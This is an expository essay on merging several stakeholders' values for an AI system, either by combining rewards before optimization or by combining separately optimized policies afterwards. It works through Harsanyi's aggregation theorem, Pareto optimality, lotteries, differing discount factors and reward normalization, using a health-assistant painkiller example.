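# Merging stakeholders' values before or after an AI system is optimized

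## The two orders of merging, and a small example

Many AI systems serve people who want different things from them. A chatbot may have millions of users, along with parents, employers and regulators who care how it behaves, and the company that builds it has to decide what it will do. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, began mostly with the simpler case of one person teaching one machine. With several people, the developer also has to merge their values. The developer can combine everyone's values into a single objective and then optimize the system for it, or optimize a behavior for each person separately and then combine the behaviors. The two orders sometimes lead to the same system and sometimes to very different ones.

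A health service might run one assistant for two groups of patients. When someone asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take with another medicine, the first group wants the assistant to give the figures directly, while the second thinks a chatbot should leave such questions to a pharmacist. People who build chatbots are familiar with this kind of disagreement. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that some researchers have stressed harmlessness, others have asked for helpful answers that don't evade the question, and others mainly want a model that is enjoyable to talk to.

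### Basic terms

A stakeholder is a person or group whose values the system should serve. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses a similar notion, in which stakeholders state preferences about the system's output, and doesn't count the company that controls the system as a stakeholder. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one stakeholder. Philosophers and economists call much the same thing utility.

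A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or response in each situation. A trained language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. A policy is deterministic if it always leads to the same action in the same situation, and stochastic otherwise. A lottery is a random choice among options with stated probabilities, such as a coin toss between two answers. Its expected value for a stakeholder is the average of that stakeholder's rewards for the options, weighted by probability. For example, an even chance of a reward of 1 or 0 has an expected value of 0.5.

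A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one stakeholder without being worse for another. A weighted sum multiplies each stakeholder's reward by a weight, which sets how much that stakeholder counts, and adds the results. The weights here always add up to 1, so two stakeholders with equal weights each have a weight of one half.

### The two procedures

To merge rewards first, the developer obtains a reward for each stakeholder, usually by training a model to predict which responses that stakeholder prefers. The developer then picks weights, adds the weighted rewards and optimizes one policy for the total. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) calls the plain sum the "naïve" answer, though it grants that the sum guarantees the largest total reward. Rewards can also be combined non-linearly. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*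 (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes such methods, including some that optimize for whichever objective is doing worst.

The drawback is that each choice of weights needs its own round of training, and small changes in the weights can change the best policy a lot. Rame and colleagues observe that a developer who wants to cover the whole range of trade-offs this way needs practically one model per possible preference.

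To merge behaviors after optimization, the developer starts with the same separate rewards, optimizes one policy for each stakeholder as if there were no others, and then merges the policies. Three stakeholders require three rounds of training, no matter how many ways of weighting them the developer later tries.

Within each order, the developer still has to choose what to combine. The earliest thing they can combine is the preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of responses and the developer fits a single reward to all the comparisons. This pools the stakeholders' preferences before anyone has written down a separate reward for each stakeholder. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that fitting one reward to people who really disagree amounts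 to a voting rule that nobody openly chose. The next thing the developer can combine is the rewards themselves.

After optimization, developers can merge the models' outputs or their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the method takes every model's probability for each possible token, raises it to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product. Rame and colleagues instead average the models' parameters into one new model. This depends on all the models having started from the same pre-trained one.

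The developer can also keep the policies separate and draw one at random. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose this as one use for a set of separately trained models. For each request, the system samples a model in proportion to its weight and returns that model's answer. The system could also use the models to give several answers side by side, produce one consensus statement, or answer with a model that matches the user's declared preference.

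The two orders are less distinct than this suggests. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied choices between two responses, with rewards that depend linearly on fixed features of the responses. They proved that if the questions in training match those in use, a model trained on pooled comparisons, which is the earliest possible merge, gives each person the same expected welfare as a system that picks a labeler at random for each question and follows that labeler's choice.

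### Choosing among policies by vote

In a third procedure, each stakeholder ranks all possible policies by how much reward the policy would bring, and a voting rule picks one. This merges rankings rather than rewards or optimized behaviors, so one stakeholder's rewards are never added to another's. The winner can be a policy that no stakeholder would have chosen to train.

As Alamdari and colleagues say, the direct version is impractical because the number of policies grows so quickly. With three possible actions in each of only twenty situations, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. They instead treat all policies, including stochastic ones, as points in a geometric body. A policy's rank for a stakeholder is then the fraction of the body's volume taken up by policies the stakeholder likes no better. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every alternative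 ranked below it, becomes the sum of these fractions across stakeholders.

### Three options

Suppose the health assistant has three possible replies to the painkiller question. Option A gives the full figures. Option B sends the patient to a pharmacist. Option C gives a cautious upper limit and advises the patient to check with a pharmacist before taking an amount close to it. The first stakeholder values these at 1, 0 and 0.8, and the second at 0, 1 and 0.8.

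| | First stakeholder | Second stakeholder | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Merging rewards first leads to C, and each stakeholder gets 0.8. This doesn't require equal weights. If the first stakeholder has weight w, A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.8, so C wins whenever w is between 0.2 and 0.8.

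If we optimize a policy for each stakeholder separately, the first always gives A and the second always gives B, so neither ever produces C. Choosing between the two policies with a fair coin gives each stakeholder an expected 0.5, which is worse for both than 0.8. Multiplying the policies' output probabilities doesn't work, because every option has probability zero under at least one policy, so every product is zero.

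Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give a starker example, with two moral theories in place of two people. One theory values three actions at 0, 99 and 100, and the other values them at 100, 99 and 0. A system that picks a theory at random and takes its highest-valued action will never take the second action, which both value at 99. They call this flaw "No Compromise".

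But a compromise can also be worse than a coin toss. Suppose option C is a vague reply that hints at a limit without stating it, and is worth 0.4 to each stakeholder. The coin still gives each of them an expected 0.5, so both prefer it to C. The equal-weight sum is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.5 for the coin, so a developer who maximizes it has no reason to toss a coin rather than give the first group its way every time.

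Maximizing any weighted sum never requires a lottery because, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes, some deterministic policy always reaches the best attainable value when the objective is linear. Merging rewards first can still require a lottery if the merged objective isn't a weighted sum. For example, if the developer maximizes the lower of the two expected rewards, the coin wins with 0.5, against 0.4 for C and 0 for A or B. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that, for a family of welfare measures that favor even distributions, mixing deterministic policies can reach fairer outcomes than any one of them.

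Some developers will not want to toss a coin. People often prefer deterministic policies for reasons of safety, accountability or interpretability, as *Divide and Conquer* (2024) notes, and a health service might too. If lotteries are ruled out, the vague version of C becomes Pareto-optimal, because moving from it to A or B makes somebody worse off. But no choice of weights selects it, since either A or B always scores at least 0.5. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) explains that, in general, weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy when stochastic policies are allowed, but can miss some when they aren't.

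Where lotteries are acceptable, how often the system draws matters. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a "doomsday button" that would be abhorrent to press under nearly all the theories but preferable to press under one with 0.1% of the weight. If the system draws at every step, the chance that it presses the button within a thousand steps is about 63%. Drawing once, before deployment, keeps the risk at 0.1%. They doubt this would help much in practice, because many teams would deploy many systems, each making its own draw.

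Voting on the three options produces a tie in both versions of the example. The first stakeholder ranks them A, C, B and the second B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, every option gets two points, whether C is worth 0.8 or 0.4. The volume method does better because it also includes lotteries, and how a stakeholder ranks C against lotteries between A and B depends on how much they like C. When C is worth 0.8, it scores 1.6 out of a possible 2, against 1 for A or B and about 0.63 for the coin. When C is worth 0.4, it scores 0.8, and the coin scores highest, at about 1.17.

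### What a favorite leaves out

In this example, optimizing separately loses information. The first stakeholder's policy shows only that A is their favorite. It would be the same whether C were worth 0.8, 0.4, or minus 50 to them. Someone who has only the two finished policies can't tell whether a good second-best option exists, let alone which one it is.

Shi and colleagues base a proof on a very similar example with four responses. The first is worth 1 to one stakeholder and −1 to the other, and the second is worth the reverse. In one case, the third is worth 0 to both stakeholders and the fourth is worth 1/2 to both. In the other case, those two values are swapped. The separately optimized policies are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only those policies can find the good compromise in both. Their general theorem is that the loss from any such method can be arbitrarily large.

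The theorem applies only when training carries no penalty for departing from the starting model, or a penalty of the wrong mathematical kind. Developers of language models normally use a penalty of the right kind, so the theorem does not apply. That penalty leaves some probability on the options a stakeholder likes less, and those probabilities carry information about the rewards.

How much the problem matters in practice depends on how often a good compromise is nobody's favorite. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the best model under a weighted sum with a procedure that picks a person at random and follows that person's ideal model. In theory the random pick can do arbitrarily badly, and the worst case is a small group with a very strong preference opposed by a large majority with a weak one. On real human choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, chatbot responses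 and trolley problems, however, the random pick lost only a limited fraction of the best attainable welfare. This gives some reason to think the three-option example is harsher than many real disagreements, but the evidence is weak because every choice in the data was between two options, so no single choice could include a compromise like C.

The example also assumes that 0.8 for one stakeholder means as much as 0.8 for the other. Multiplying the first stakeholder's rewards by ten, to 10, 0 and 8, wouldn't change what they want, but it would give A the highest equal-weight sum. The example also leaves open whether an equal chance is worth anything in itself to the person who loses the toss. The weighted sum gives it no value, and the best-known argument for that sum, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, assumes only that social preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under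 risk and respect what everyone agrees on. The rewards may also reflect a disagreement about facts. For instance, the second group may want a pharmacist only because it believes chatbots get doses wrong. Finally, the example assumes perfect training, whereas a real developer has only estimates of what each group wants and a model that only roughly maximizes them.

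## Harsanyi's theorem and the case for one combined objective

The best-known argument for merging rewards first comes from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that a group that handles risk consistently and never overrides what all its members agree on must rank its options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem applies to any agent that acts for several others. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives as possible examples the EU acting for its member states, a family acting for its members, and an AI agent acting for a collection of humans.

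### The premises

The first premise is about the stakeholders. Each has preferences over lotteries, and those preferences obey four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in the 1940s:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the stakeholder finds at least one as good as the other.
- Transitivity: a stakeholder who likes X no less than Y, and Y no less than Z, also likes X no less than Z.
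- Independence: if the stakeholder prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same chance of some third lottery into both doesn't change that.
- Continuity: if the stakeholder prefers A to C and C to B, some lottery between A and B is exactly as good to them as C.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone has such preferences, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. These numbers come from choices between gambles. In the three-option example, the first stakeholder values C at 0.8 because C for certain is as good to them as an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, so adding a constant to all of a stakeholder's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change their preferences.

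The second premise is that the group's preferences obey the same four axioms. For an AI system, these preferences are the ranking of lotteries that the system acts on. The third premise, Pareto indifference, is that if every stakeholder finds two lotteries equally good, so does the group.

It follows that the group's utility W has the form

W = c + w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U₁ to Uₙ are the stakeholders' utilities, the w's are fixed weights, and c is a constant that affects no choice. None of the premises mentions adding anything up. That matters historically, because the early utilitarians simply assumed it. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum everyone's good but never explained why they should sum it.

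### Why the group has to add

A small extension of the example is enough to see how the proof works. Give the health assistant a fourth reply, O, in which it refuses to answer. O is worth 0 to both stakeholders. Put the group's zero at O as well, and write w₁ for the group's utility for A and w₂ for its utility for B. The group's utility for C still looks like a free choice. But compare two lotteries:

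- a 50% chance of C and a 50% chance of O
- a 40% chance of A, a 40% chance of B and a 20% chance of O

The first lottery gives each stakeholder an expected utility of half of 0.8, or 0.4. The second gives each a 40% chance of their favorite, which is also worth 0.4. Both stakeholders are indifferent between the lotteries, so the group must be too. Since the group ranks lotteries by expected utility, half its utility for C must equal 0.4w₁ + 0.4w₂. Its utility for C is therefore 0.8w₁ + 0.8w₂, the weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities.

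The same comparison works for any other reply. Suppose a reply is worth a to the first stakeholder and b to the second, both between 0 and 1. Then a 50% chance of that reply is as good for everyone as an a/2 chance of A and a b/2 chance of B, if both lotteries give O otherwise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof of this kind in which two people, Ann and Bob, share out fruit. They attribute the addition mainly to the laws of probability. The Pareto premise connects an outcome that benefits both people to a lottery that benefits one or the other.

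This version of the proof needs a reply that only the first stakeholder values, another that only the second values, and a third that neither values. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's own proof also implicitly assumed that one can freely recombine different people's outcomes. They find this harmless in ethics, where any logically possible case will do. The assumption would be less harmless for an AI system with a limited set of replies, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) proves the result without Harsanyi's implicit assumptions, and Hänni gives a short proof for any finite set of outcomes. In the short proof, each stakeholder's utilities for all the outcomes form a row of numbers. If the group's row isn't a weighted sum of those rows plus a constant, some shift of probability between outcomes raises the group's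 expected utility but leaves every stakeholder's unchanged. Starting from an equal chance of every outcome, a small shift of that kind leaves all the stakeholders indifferent but not the group, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

### The sign and size of the weights

Pareto indifference alone doesn't make the weights positive. Without O, no two different lotteries over A, B and C are equally good for both stakeholders, so any group ranking of the three options satisfies Pareto indifference. The group could assign a utility of 1 to A and B and 0 to C. That is still a weighted sum, but with a weight of −5/3 on each stakeholder. This group would rather toss a coin between A and B than choose C, although both its members prefer C to the coin toss.

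A stronger Pareto premise rules this out. Danan et al. state two versions of the theorem in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*. If the group only has to share its members' unanimous indifference, the weights can be any real numbers. If it has to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, the weights are zero or more. To make every weight positive, the group must also strictly prefer a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody. With O back in the example, A is better than O for the first stakeholder and no worse for the second, so the group must prefer A to O, and w₁ must be positive.

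Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, assumes Pareto indifference instead of the stronger premise so that the group can give a sociopath's preferences negative weight.

The premises don't determine the size of the weights. If we multiply the first stakeholder's utilities by ten and divide their weight by ten, the group's preferences stay the same. Even on a given scale, a group that gives the first stakeholder a weight of 0.9 chooses A, a group that weights both equally chooses C, and both groups satisfy every premise. If two stakeholders have identical preferences and we put their utilities on the same scale, only the total of their weights matters, so their individual weights aren't unique. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, note that the weights are unique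 if, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem may depend on the utilities they are supposed to combine, in which case the formula isn't really utilitarian. Mongin (1994) answered by restating the theorem for a rule that must work for many different sets of utilities. In that setting, d'Aspremont and Mongin add an anonymity axiom, under which it doesn't matter who has which utility level, and get equal weights. But equal weights are meaningful only once we have decided what counts as one unit of utility for each person, which the theorem doesn't specify.

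### Pareto-optimal policies and supporting weights

A developer might only want a Pareto-optimal policy, regardless of whether a group can have preferences of its own. This goal also leads to a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities, provided the stakeholders agree on the probabilities and the system can choose among policies at random.

Each policy is a point whose horizontal coordinate is the first stakeholder's expected utility and whose vertical coordinate is the second's. A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.8, 0.8). With lotteries among them, the attainable policies form a triangle. The Pareto-optimal ones lie on the two edges that meet at C. The fair coin flip between A and B is at (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of the third edge, which faces the origin.

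All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and a higher sum moves the line up and to the right. The policy that maximizes the sum is the last point of the triangle that the line touches as the sum increases. For any Pareto-optimal policy, the region above and to the right of it contains no attainable policy. That region and the triangle are both convex, meaning that each contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so some straight line through the policy separates them. The slope of this line gives the weights, and neither weight can be negative because an upward-sloping line would cut through the region. The policy therefore maximizes a weighted sum with nonnegative weights.

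Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, apply this to a machine that several people build or buy together. They assume the machine can pick one of several policies at random at the start and follow it to the end, which makes the attainable set convex. They also show that fixed weights fail when the owners have different beliefs.

Conversely, as Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, a policy that maximizes a weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal if all the weights are positive, but may not be if a weight is zero. Suppose the assistant could also give the full figures while mocking the second stakeholder for being timid, which is worth 1 to the first stakeholder and −1 to the second. If all the weight is on the first stakeholder, this reply ties with A, but it is not Pareto-optimal because A is better for the second stakeholder and no worse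 for the first. Critch and Russell state their result in both directions for nonnegative weights, but the step from weights to Pareto optimality needs positive ones. When there are finitely many options and the system can use any lottery over them, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some sum with positive weights, so requiring positive weights rules none of them out.

### When a random draw wastes nothing

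The supporting weights give an exact test for merging behaviors afterwards by drawing one policy at random. If a lottery over several policies is Pareto-optimal, it maximizes the weighted sum for some set of weights. The lottery's weighted sum is the average of the sums for the policies it might draw, so it can reach the maximum only if each of those policies does. The same weights must therefore make every policy in the lottery optimal. Conversely, if one set of positive weights makes several policies optimal, any lottery over them is Pareto-optimal.

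A and B tie only when the two stakeholders have equal weights, and then each scores 0.5 while C scores 0.8. No lottery between A and B is therefore Pareto-optimal, whatever the odds. For example, a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B gives the stakeholders 0.9 and 0.1, which is worse than the 0.9 and 0.4 they get from an even chance of A or C. A lottery between A and C is Pareto-optimal, because the two tie for the highest weighted score when the first stakeholder has a weight of 0.8. If C is instead the vague reply worth 0.4, A and B tie for the highest score at equal weights, so a coin flip between them is Pareto-optimal.

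A random draw can be wasteful even when no compromise reply exists. Suppose patients ask the assistant two questions, one about painkillers and one about doses for infants. For each question, it can only give figures or send them to a pharmacist. The first stakeholder cares more about the painkiller question, and the second cares more about the infant question.

| | First stakeholder | Second stakeholder |
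|---|---|---|
| Painkillers: figures | 3 | 0 |
| Painkillers: pharmacist | 0 | 1 |
| Infant doses: figures | 1 | 0 |
| Infant doses: pharmacist | 0 | 3 |

The first stakeholder's favorite policy gives figures both times, and the second's always sends people to a pharmacist. Each of these policies is worth 4 to one stakeholder and nothing to the other, so choosing between them with a fair coin gives each stakeholder an expected 2. A policy that gives figures for painkillers but sends parents to a pharmacist is worth 3 to each stakeholder. In the test, the two replies about painkillers tie when the first stakeholder has a weight of 1/4, and the two about infants tie at 3/4, so no single weight makes both favorite policies optimal.

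Most real systems answer many kinds of question, and people rarely give those questions the same relative importance. A draw between favorite policies would therefore probably miss trades like this one quite often. Each stakeholder does better on their own scale, so the gain doesn't depend on comparing their utilities.

### Why a group should obey the axioms

The second premise is the most open to doubt. The axioms are contested even for individuals, and a group isn't a person. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, treats a close relative of the independence axiom as a compelling requirement for serious policy decisions. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue that if the individuals are rational, a rule for combining their preferences should preserve that rationality. Neither answer would persuade someone who thinks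 groups are different from individuals. Under the axioms, a group that is indifferent between A and B must also be indifferent between either option and a coin toss to choose between them. Critics since Peter Diamond in 1967 have replied that the toss may be fairer.

Some respectable ways of making joint decisions also break the axioms. The Nash bargaining solution picks the option that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. Peitler and Schlag point out that it can't come from a social preference that obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In the two-question example, suppose both stakeholders get 0 without a deal. If they bargain over the painkiller question alone, they settle on a fair coin flip, worth 1.5 to the first and 0.5 to the second. If they bargain over the infant question alone, they also settle on a fair coin flip, with those values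 reversed. Each agreement is Pareto-optimal taken by itself, but the first is supported by weights of 1/4 and 3/4 and the second by weights of 3/4 and 1/4, so no fixed weights would lead to both.

Bargaining question by question leaves each stakeholder with a total of 2, while bargaining once over the whole policy gives each of them 3. This gain is a better reason for them to want fixed weights than any appeal to the rationality of groups. If they settle everything in advance, with shared probabilities, any Pareto-optimal policy they choose will maximize some weighted sum of their utilities. *A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post, uses the same mathematics to argue that a person with several values should maximize a linear combination of them. The post presents this as a reason to behave rationally, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide.

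A commenter on the post objected that this gets things backwards, because if you first pick an acceptable Pareto-optimal policy and then work out which weights would have led to it, you optimized before you had any weights. I think "backwards" is too strong, but the commenter is right about the order.

The theorem constrains the finished policy but not how the developer finds it. As the commenters on *A fungibility theorem* agreed, a weighted sum can always describe the chosen policy afterwards, even if nobody used one to choose it. A developer who bargains or votes over whole policies may therefore reach a Pareto-optimal one without adding rewards together. This generally isn't possible if the developer has only the stakeholders' favorite policies, because C appears in neither of them.

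The Pareto premise has its own difficulties. Hänni suspects that it is acceptable only when people's preferences concern their own welfare. The second group of patients, for example, may want pharmacists to handle everyone's questions, including the first group's, and it isn't obvious that this wish should count. People can also agree on a choice only because they disagree about the facts. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that Harsanyi's theorems don't extend from risk, where the probabilities are given, to uncertainty, where beliefs may differ.

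### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark argued that it does not. The theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent preferences between gambles, and its premises do not imply that these utilities measure well-being.

Suppose both stakeholders dislike risk. Compared with their worst option, C gives each of them only 40% of the well-being gain that their favorite would, but they assign C a utility of 0.8 because it is safe. Total well-being is then 1 for A or B and 0.8 for C, so a utilitarian who adds up well-being picks A or B, whereas adding up utilities favors C. That utilitarian would also prefer a coin toss between A and B to C, even though both stakeholders prefer C.

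Harsanyi replied that if Sen accepts that policy should maximize a sum of these utilities, then refusing to call them welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was entitled to miss it. On her view, people who talked about well-being before the 1940s agreed on which lives were better but hadn't settled what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. She compares this to asking whether one cubic package is twice as big as another without saying whether "big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Harsanyi's utilities are one legitimate way to make the idea precise, and on that reading the theorem does support a weighted form of utilitarianism.

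Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen on the narrow point, but they still value the theorem because it ties a society's attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. If people should be cautious about risks to their own well-being, society should give priority to the worse off. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a higher total utility than one person with 10 and another with none, although the total well-being is the same.

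The Sen–Weymark objection matters little for a developer who wants to serve people's preferences, since Harsanyi's theorem is about preferences. It matters much more if the developer claims to maximize welfare. Even the argument from preferences needs rewards that predict how people choose between gambles, but reward models for chatbots usually get their scale from how often people pick one response over another.

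### What a single reward can express

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of situations, or states, and collects rewards along the way. The standard setup uses a scalar Markovian reward, a single number that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when such a reward can replace a rule that trades off several rewards and still rank all policies in the same order. They proved that it can do so only if the rule amounts to a linear weighting, and they describe the result as an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem. It doesn't follow directly from Harsanyi's theorem because an agent may have infinitely many possible histories and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

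Several goals that a developer might reasonably have fail this test, except in degenerate cases:

- maximizing the first reward and using the second only to break ties
- maximizing whichever reward is lowest
- meeting a minimum level on as many rewards as possible
- maximizing one reward once another has reached a minimum level

A and B each leave one stakeholder with 0, while a fair coin flip between them gives each stakeholder 0.5 in expectation, so the second goal ranks the coin flip above both A and B. No single scalar reward can produce this ranking, because the coin flip's expected reward is the average of the rewards for A and B, and an average can't be higher than both.

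The result concerns the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate note that if the developer only wants the best policy to rank first, some reward will achieve this as long as that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. When C is worth 0.8, a reward of 1 for C and 0 for everything else is enough. But the developer has to know which policy is best before writing the reward, and training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the ranking of the others matters. A developer can still merge rewards first with a non-linear rule, but this requires algorithms built for the purpose.

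### Stakeholders with different time horizons

Even a plain weighted sum has problems when stakeholders discount the future at different rates. A discount factor is the number by which a stakeholder multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Pitis's example is a person torn between work and play, but its numbers can also describe a machine that serves two stakeholders. One stakeholder gets a reward of 0.5 whenever the machine plays and has a discount factor of 0.5. The other gets a reward of 0.3 whenever it works and has a discount factor of 0.9.

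| Plan | Play stakeholder | Work stakeholder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But if the machine recalculates the next day with the same weights, it gets the same table and puts off work again. It ends up playing forever, which has the lowest sum of the four plans.

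To follow its original plan, the machine has to change the weights over time. From the first day's perspective, each step of delay halves the value of play but reduces the value of work by only a tenth, so the balance shifts toward work by a factor of 1.8 per step. The machine therefore has to keep track of how long it has been running. Pitis proves a general version of this result. If stakeholders can have any discount factors, no rule for combining their preferences can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference, give every stakeholder some influence, and keep the combined preferences about tomorrow the same when tomorrow comes. The proof shows that the group's discount factor would have to equal every stakeholder's, so the problem disappears when all stakeholders have the same discount factor.

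Pitis's solution is to let the combined reward depend on history, which takes one extra parameter per objective. This keeps the machine consistent, but the impatient stakeholder loses influence over time. After ten steps, the patient stakeholder's weight relative to the impatient one's has grown by a factor of about 357. Pitis also suggests a compromise that gives up some consistency to treat later generations more fairly.

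Optimizing separately for each stakeholder produces one policy that always plays and another that always works. The machine can avoid the inconsistency by tossing a coin between them on the first day and following the chosen policy from then on. This gives the play stakeholder an expected 0.5 and the work stakeholder 1.5. Playing once and then working forever also gives the play stakeholder 0.5, but it gives the work stakeholder 2.7.

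## Reward scales that cannot be compared, and the incentive to exaggerate

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the scale of each stakeholder's rewards, but the sum depends on it. Multiplying the first stakeholder's rewards in the painkiller example by a positive number doesn't change their preferences, but any number above 4 makes a developer who merges rewards first switch from C to A. If we multiply by 5, for example, A, B and C are worth 5, 0 and 4 to the first stakeholder, and the sums are 5 for A, 1 for B and 4.8 for C.

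A developer who merges behaviors after training doesn't have this problem, at least if training only maximizes reward. The first stakeholder's policy always gives A on either scale, so a coin toss between the two policies also stays the same. If training also penalizes departures from the starting model, larger rewards move the policy further from that model, and the scale matters again.

### Why behavior doesn't reveal the scale

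A developer can't learn which scale is right by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer rewards from behavior, can find a reward that would explain what someone does. But Alamdari and colleagues point out that doubling that reward or adding a constant to it leaves the person's best policy unchanged, so the developer can't tell the versions apart by observation. Offering people gambles helps only a little. The first stakeholder's choices show that C lies 80% of the way from B to A, but not how large the gap between A and B is compared with the second stakeholder's.

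The comparisons that developers use to train chatbots fix a reward scale for each person, but that scale measures how consistently the person chooses rather than how much the outcome matters to them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of such comparisons, the gap between two responses' rewards determines how often a person picks the one with the higher reward. A gap of 1 means they pick it 73% of the time, and a gap of 5 means 99.3%. Someone with a mild opinion who reads carefully may choose more consistently than someone in a hurry whose health depends on the answer.

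### Giving everyone the same range

The most common remedy is to rescale each stakeholder's rewards so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1 before adding. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. It cancels the factor of 5 and restores the original numbers, so C wins again.

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, traces the best-known argument for relative utilitarianism to the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who in 1999 derived it from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for merging rankings. Arrow had proved that no rule can satisfy all his conditions. The condition at issue here requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each member ranks those two. Brandl illustrates the problem with a case just like the painkiller example, in which two people value three options at 1, 0, α and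 at 0, 1, α. Each person ranks the options in the same order whether α is 0.01 or 0.99, so Arrow's condition requires the group's ranking to stay the same too. Brandl thinks it reasonable for the third option to come last when α is near 0 and first when it is near 1. Relative utilitarianism allows this, and puts the third option first whenever α is above 0.5.

The usual objection is that the result depends on which options are listed. Suppose the developer adds a reply D, which refuses to answer and locks the patient out of the chat until they have called a pharmacist. The first stakeholder values D at −4. The second values it at 0, the same as A. D is nobody's favorite and has no chance of winning, but adding it widens the first stakeholder's range to five units, which normalization shrinks back to one.

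| | First stakeholder, normalized | Second stakeholder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.8 | 1.76 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between B and C now looks small for the first stakeholder, so the choice changes from C to B. Whoever draws up the list could do this on purpose.

Only options that extend a stakeholder's range can change the result in this way, which offers some protection. Peitler and Schlag derive relative utilitarianism from the condition that removing an option changes nothing about the others if every stakeholder finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining options. D fails this condition because the first stakeholder finds it worse than everything else.

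Peitler and Schlag also consider two sets of options over which to normalize. If the developer uses only the options available now, the ranking of two options may change when a third becomes available. If the developer uses every option possible in the setting, preferences about unavailable options affect the choice. They borrow an example about five children in a kindergarten. Option x gives four of them 1,001 toys each, but the fifth dies of an illness. Option y gives the same four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If x and y are the only options, each child's scale runs from one to the other, and x wins by 4 to 1. If the scales also cover outcomes in which one of the other children dies, an extra toy is worth almost nothing on any child's scale, and y wins.

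The wider range is clearly better in this case. But the developer then has to decide which outcomes count as possible, and in the painkiller example that decision determines whether the assistant gives B or C. Even a wide range doesn't measure how much people have at stake, because someone who hardly cares about any of the outcomes gets the same range as someone who cares a great deal. Using the same range for everyone is easier to defend as a way to give them an equal say.

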